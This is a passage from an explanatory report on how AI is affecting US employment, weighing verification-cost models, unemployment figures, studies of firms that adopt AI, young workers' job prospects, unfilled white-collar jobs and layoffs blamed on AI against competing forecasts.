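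|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, fall in the safe zone because a person can judge the output in seconds. Long tasks for agents tend to fall in the runaway zone. Catalini and colleagues argue that using unverified work there becomes "privately rational", meaning it benefits the firm even if it harms others.

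Suppose, for example, that an expert check costs $30, and 5% of an agent's results contain an error that does $1,000 of damage. Checking each result prevents $50 of damage on average, so it is worth doing. But if the firm bears only $200 of the damage from each error and its customers bear the rest, checking saves the firm only $10 on average. It will skip the check unless a law, an insurer or a customer makes it pay for more of the damage.

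Firms could instead use AI to check AI, which Catalini and colleagues call a tempting shortcut. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* explains that two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors and create false confidence. This objection applies to the AI reviewers that He and colleagues studied. The rate of reversed changes stayed flat, but that doesn't rule out shared errors, because people reverse a change only after someone notices a fault. The objection applies much less to the Theorem project, where a conventional program did the final check. In fields where people can state precisely what they want, the cost to verify may therefore fall faster than it does in the model.

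### The codifier's curse

People who check AI's work may also help make themselves unnecessary. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. A senior lawyer who corrects AI-drafted contracts leaves a record of each error and how she fixed it. Her firm can use that record to train a system to avoid or catch such errors, leaving her less to correct. Refusing to take part would protect her only if other experts also refused.

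The curse is strongest for errors that recur. On The a16z Show's *AI Just Gave You Superpowers* (2026), Catalini described verification as applying what a person has learned from a lifetime of situations, including rare exceptions that no data set contains. He expected the need for this judgment to shrink, and said that a good engineer reviewing code already needed less of it in March 2026 than in December 2025.

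Automation can also reduce the supply of people who can check AI's work. People learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, so a firm that automates entry-level tasks trains fewer future experts. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the missing junior loop. If firms lose expertise this way faster than they can record it, the remaining experts will be scarce and well paid, but if firms record it faster than they lose it, they will need fewer experts.

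Much of this supports Srinivasan. His prediction that spending will move toward prompting and verifying follows from the model, in which the middle becomes cheap while whatever stays scarce keeps its price. The model also predicts the company structure he describes, in which people set the goal, machines do the work and people vouch for the result. Catalini and colleagues call this a "sandwich".

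The paper is much less helpful to Sacks. On the podcast, Catalini imagined one director or a small team at the top of the sandwich and "an army or a small army" of expert verifiers at the bottom, whereas the paper describes the bottom layer as shrinking and overstretched. Sacks also assumed that AI output needs verification before it can "drive business value", but in the paper's model a firm can profit from work that nobody has verified.

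Firms have a reason to skip checking if it remains expensive, and they need fewer people to do it if it becomes cheap. Human checking is most likely to last where someone can require it, as Utah did for the first 100 patients, but even Utah had already planned to relax the requirement.

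## What employment data show so far

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, fifteen months after Sacks called the job-loss narrative overhyped. It had risen from 4.4% in September 2025 to 4.6% that November, a four-year high that CFO Dive linked to government layoffs. Amodei had warned that unemployment could reach 20%. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, that would mean 34 million people looking for work, compared with about 7 million now.

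The unemployment rate fell to 4% in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, as Rainey reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Analysts had expected employers to add about 90,000. About 178,000 people left the labour force in the same month. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it falls when unemployed people stop looking. If 41 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed and one stops looking, the rate drops from 4.1% to 4.0% without anyone finding a job.

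The labour force shrank by 1 million over the year, though not necessarily because of AI. WBHM's *The U.S. added just 64,000 jobs in November* explained in December 2025 that baby boomers were retiring quickly and the government's crackdown on immigration was limiting the number of new workers, so the economy needed fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Even if all 1 million had stayed in the labour force and failed to find work, the unemployment rate would be only about 4.6%.

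Economists disagreed about the November figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought hiring had slowed because almost everyone who wanted a job had one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw a "low hire, low fire" economy. Wages had risen 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. This fits Long's view better, since employers who are short of staff usually offer higher pay.

### Workers in AI-exposed occupations

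A low national unemployment rate could hide higher unemployment in the occupations that AI affects most. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, divides workers into five groups by their occupations' exposure to AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed group. The brief concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small for now.

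Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar result that month using a different measure of exposure, based on the tasks people use Claude to automate. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as writing that we "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". McCrory's explanation is close to Sacks's. He found no occupation in the O\*NET database for which Claude handles every task, and argued that complex work still needs people to direct AI systems and catch their errors.

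Lichtenberg presented this as a rebuttal of Amodei, McCrory's chief executive, but McCrory and Amodei were talking about different periods. McCrory said he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later, while Amodei's warning covered up to five years. Amodei had not dropped the warning either. In June, a month after Sacks claimed that he had walked it back, Amodei argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

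Both comparisons can miss people who fail to enter an occupation, because labour surveys usually classify unemployed people by their last job. If a law graduate who has only worked in a café can't find a legal job, she counts as an unemployed café worker if she is looking for work and as an employed one if she goes back to the café, so she doesn't raise unemployment among lawyers in either case.

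Businesses report little change. The Census Bureau asked them how their use of AI had affected total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The answers were similar two years earlier. But the survey counts firms, not jobs, so one large employer's cuts could outweigh many small firms' gains. A manager who decided not to fill a planned post could also truthfully answer "no change".

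### Firms that spend heavily on AI

Sacks shared a study that goes further and associates AI with job growth. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) follows 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. It uses payment data from Ramp, which processes card payments and bills for businesses, to identify which firms pay for AI. Its employment records come from Revelio Labs, which compiles them from online professional profiles.

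A firm counted as an adopter from the start of its first three-month run of spending at least $100 a month on AI. The third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee in those three months counted as heavy adopters, and the rest as light adopters.

| | Never adopted | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average staff | 104 | 193 | 27 |
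| Median staff growth in the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Estimated change in staff after adoption | – | −0.6% | +10.2% |

The last row is an average over the first two years, and the figure for light adopters is not statistically different from zero. Heavy adopters also employed 12% more entry-level workers than the researchers would have expected without AI, and they expanded in sales, administration, engineering and customer service.

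Heavy adopters were already growing quickly before they bought any AI, so AI may not explain their later growth. A start-up that raises money from investors, for example, might use it both to hire people and to buy them AI tools. About a third of all adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of the firms that never adopted AI. Fortune (2026) also noted that the heaviest spenders on AI might have been growing regardless of it.

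Kharazian and colleagues tried to solve this by comparing heavy adopters with firms that became heavy adopters later. This accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as those between ambitious start-ups and family restaurants, but it doesn't remove the bias if firms tend to buy AI just as they start to expand, as in the example. There are signs of this in the data. In 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months that the researchers checked, staff numbers at the two groups of heavy adopters already differed by a statistically significant amount. When they looked at each sector separately, the gains were significant only in information, which includes software, internet and media companies.

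The numbers of jobs involved are also small. Multiplying the number of firms by their average staff gives about 44,000 workers at heavy adopters and 768,000 at light ones. A 10.2% gain at the heavy adopters would be roughly 4,500 jobs. The margin of error for the light adopters runs from a loss of nearly 4% to a gain of more than 2%, so they could have lost several times as many jobs as the heavy adopters gained.

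SmarterX's *True or False* reports a blunter objection from Paul Roetzer, the company's founder. He said the research is "basically meaningless" unless it shows whether fast-growing firms, which have always hired people, are hiring as many as they would have before AI. A company growing by 40%, for example, might now add 30 employees where it once would have added 300.

That is too harsh, because the comparison with later adopters is meant to estimate how many people these firms would have hired without AI, and it suggests they would have hired fewer. But Roetzer is right that the study can't show whether firms now need fewer workers for each extra million dollars of sales, since it has no data on sales. It also can't show whether the heavy adopters took business from rivals who then cut staff. Roetzer pointed out that one company with 50,000 employees that shrinks by a fifth eliminates 10,000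 jobs, more than twice the rough estimate of the jobs all the heavy adopters added.

### Young workers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, who doesn't expect a jobs apocalypse. In August 2026 he said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). That month he and two colleagues published new figures showing that young people in AI-exposed occupations were falling further behind.

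Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records up to June 2026 from ADP, a payroll company, covering millions of US workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The first version of the paper, from August 2025, found a 13% relative decline. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, but the researchers confirm in *Highlights from the new revision* (2026) that the gap kept widening through mid-2026.

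The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89, a fall of 11%.

Unemployment can stay low despite a gap of this size because the group is small. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 2% of all employees, a 19% shortfall would reduce total employment by less than 0.4%. Older workers and less exposed occupations have not seen similar disruption, which is why Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes the overall changes as small. The difficulty is more visible among recent graduates, whose unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR.

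Timing is the main reason to doubt that AI caused all of this. Hiring of young people in exposed occupations turned down around 2022, when AI models could do much less than they can now. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March of that year, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Higher rates make growth more expensive to fund, which matters a great deal to technology companies, and these companies employ many people in exposed occupations. Many technology companies had also overhired during the pandemic. Remote work may have contributed too, since juniors learn more slowly away from their colleagues, which makes them less worth hiring.

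SIEPR describes two studies that found the decline in hiring began after the first interest rate rises but before ChatGPT's release. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues controlled for such causes, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. So something other than AI probably explains much of the early drop, while AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline. The gap has also kept widening long after the pandemic hiring boom ended, which makes overhiring a less convincing explanation each year.

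Differences between the samples may explain why the Stanford study finds fewer young workers while the Ramp study finds more entry-level jobs. Ramp's heavy adopters are mostly small, expanding companies, while the ADP records used in the Stanford study cover a far larger group of employers. The Stanford study also estimates exposure from workers' occupations, without data on whether their employers use AI. Entry-level jobs could therefore be growing at AI-intensive start-ups while disappearing at larger, older firms. In that case, some young programmers could find work at start-ups, but there may not be enough of those jobs for everyone.

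### Jobs that employers never filled

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend, about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, add that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

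A company can shrink without dismissing anyone if it doesn't replace everyone who leaves. SmarterX reports that about 2% of employees at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks leave voluntarily each month. Palo Alto replaces them with people who are good with AI. A company that lost staff at the same rate but filled only half the vacancies would be about 11% smaller after a year.

Layoff counts would not include those jobs, and the people who would have filled them might not show up in the unemployment rate either. A graduate who kept looking for work would count as unemployed, but one who took a job in a shop would count as employed, and one who went back to university might leave the labour force.

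The estimate of 1.5 million depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment without AI would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than that trend after 2019, almost a third of the gap would disappear. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may explain some of the gap. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, but if firms were overstaffed in April 2023, part of it is a correction.

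Two other findings make AI a plausible contributor. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level workers was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) also finds that finance, information, and professional and business services have kept producing more with fewer people. This is what would happen in the example of the 100 lawyers if demand grew too slowly to make up for the time AI saves. But these sectors have been losing jobs since late 2022, so AI can't have started the decline by itself.

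### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

US companies announced 87,714 job cuts that they attributed to AI in the first five months of 2026, or about 17,500 a month. These made up 22% of all announced cuts. Ellison reports the count, which comes from the employment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

This is a count of the explanations employers gave, and employers have reasons to choose a flattering one. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI is making the company more efficient. Sam Altman has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. SIEPR notes that some companies also cut staff to free up money for AI investments. AI is a reason for those layoffs, but it isn't doing the work of the people who left.

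The count could also be too low. Employers may prefer not to tell the public or their remaining staff that software has replaced someone. Human resources executives say that AI's effects are more evident when companies merge roles or avoid hiring, and neither would be counted as an AI layoff. Sacks was right in May to call individual layoffs anecdotes, but for both reasons the total is also poor evidence for or against his claim.

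### Why these figures cannot settle the forecast

Most people still don't use AI much at work. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used it daily in the third quarter of 2026. SIEPR reports that about 20% of firms use AI by the Census Bureau's measure, and most of those use it for only a few purposes. The absence of mass job loss is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if most office workers handed their longer tasks to AI agents every day.

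Companies may take years to reorganise around a new technology. They invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but the economic returns became visible only in the late 1990s, after firms had bought new software, retrained workers and changed how they operated. SIEPR also describes a large Danish study in which AI had changed how workers spent their time but had not yet changed their employment, hours or earnings.

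The employment data also lag behind the technology. Ramp's records end in February 2026 and the ADP records end in June, but OpenAI's agents finished a much larger share of research tasks without help in October than in March. Any effect of that improvement on hiring would mostly come after these records end.

This evidence does not show that job losses are inevitable. Slashdot's *The Jobs Apocalypse Is Postponed. An AI Jobs Boom Is Here* (2026) quotes The Economist's judgment that the first effects on employment "look positive". The effects might stay positive if cheaper work keeps attracting new customers, but early gains can give way to losses, as Bessen found in textiles, steel and cars.

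Amodei's warning covered the period from one to five years after May 2025, or May 2026 to May 2030. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 and 4.0% after a year and a half. That counts against a rapid collapse but doesn't yet refute his warning, because the period hasn't ended.
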